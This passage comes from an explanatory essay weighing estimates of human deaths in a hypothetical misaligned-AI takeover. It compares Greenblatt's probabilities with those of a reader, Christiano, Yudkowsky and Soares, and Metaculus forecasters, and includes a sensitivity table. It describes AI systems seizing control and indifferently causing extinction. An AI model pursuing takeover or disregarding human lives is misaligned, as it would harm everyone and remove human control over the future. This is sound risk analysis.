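One reader who replied to Greenblatt found his reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader put the chance that training would produce the right kind of concern at only about 1 per cent. In the reader's view, developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably also have prevented the takeover. If developers only partly succeeded in making it care, the AI might prefer simulated people who praised it all day and took few resources to run.

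The reader put another 1 per cent on trade with humans in parallel branches of history where developers had solved alignment, and 5 to 10 per cent on trade with aliens. The aliens would have to care that humans in particular existed, and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

The reader's point about training counts most against the idea that developers could deliberately instil concern for humans, but an AI might also acquire a little concern by accident. Christiano expects preferences to form in messy ways and sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Nobody has observed the preferences of an AI powerful enough to take over, so there is no direct evidence on this question.

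Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction if any group builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little and that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

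Greenblatt agrees with that last point. He disagrees mainly about how likely an AI is to not care about humans at all, and finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Soares is also less certain than the book's title suggests. In the discussion with Christiano, he said he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future, perhaps in an alien zoo. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers its central thesis unproven.

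### How one guess changes the total

The table changes one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time and keeps the others fixed. It treats the three causes of extinction as independent, which gives a starting total of 22 per cent instead of his rounded figure of 25 per cent.

| Input changed | Greenblatt's guess | New value | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 22% | 50% |
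| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 50% | 54% | 70% |
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 85% | 86% | 91% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself | 5% | 20% | 35% | 58% |
| Deaths if humanity survives | 35% | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Deaths if humanity survives | 35% | 60% | 22% | 69% |

The row with an 85 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion roughly matches the reader's view. If an AI has only a 15 per cent chance of caring about people at all, and an AI that does not care kills everyone, then about 85 per cent of takeovers end in extinction. Changing that one guess brings Greenblatt's estimate close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

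The chance of extinction during the takeover has a smaller effect, partly because Greenblatt puts it at only 5 per cent. Raising it to 20 per cent would add 12 percentage points to the total chance of extinction. But 20 per cent would be hard to justify from pathogens alone, given RAND's doubts about whether a disease could reach every isolated community.

### Other estimates

Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. Another commenter in the same discussion first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, but soon lowered this to about a third, and later to about 20 per cent. The commenter made these changes after thinking further about the same arguments, without new data.

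Forecasts by larger groups are no more stable. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a forecast of whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 per cent. On one copy of the page, 241 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 45 per cent, with a range of 13 to 86 per cent. A sidebar on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) shows 26 per cent for the same question. Neither number is directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because an AI catastrophe need not involve a takeover.

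Greenblatt thinks preventing a takeover would be about equally urgent whether it would kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent, because the survivors would still have lost control of their future. One commenter in the discussion with Soares objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared false certainty about extinction to telling people that missing the next climate target will soon kill everyone.
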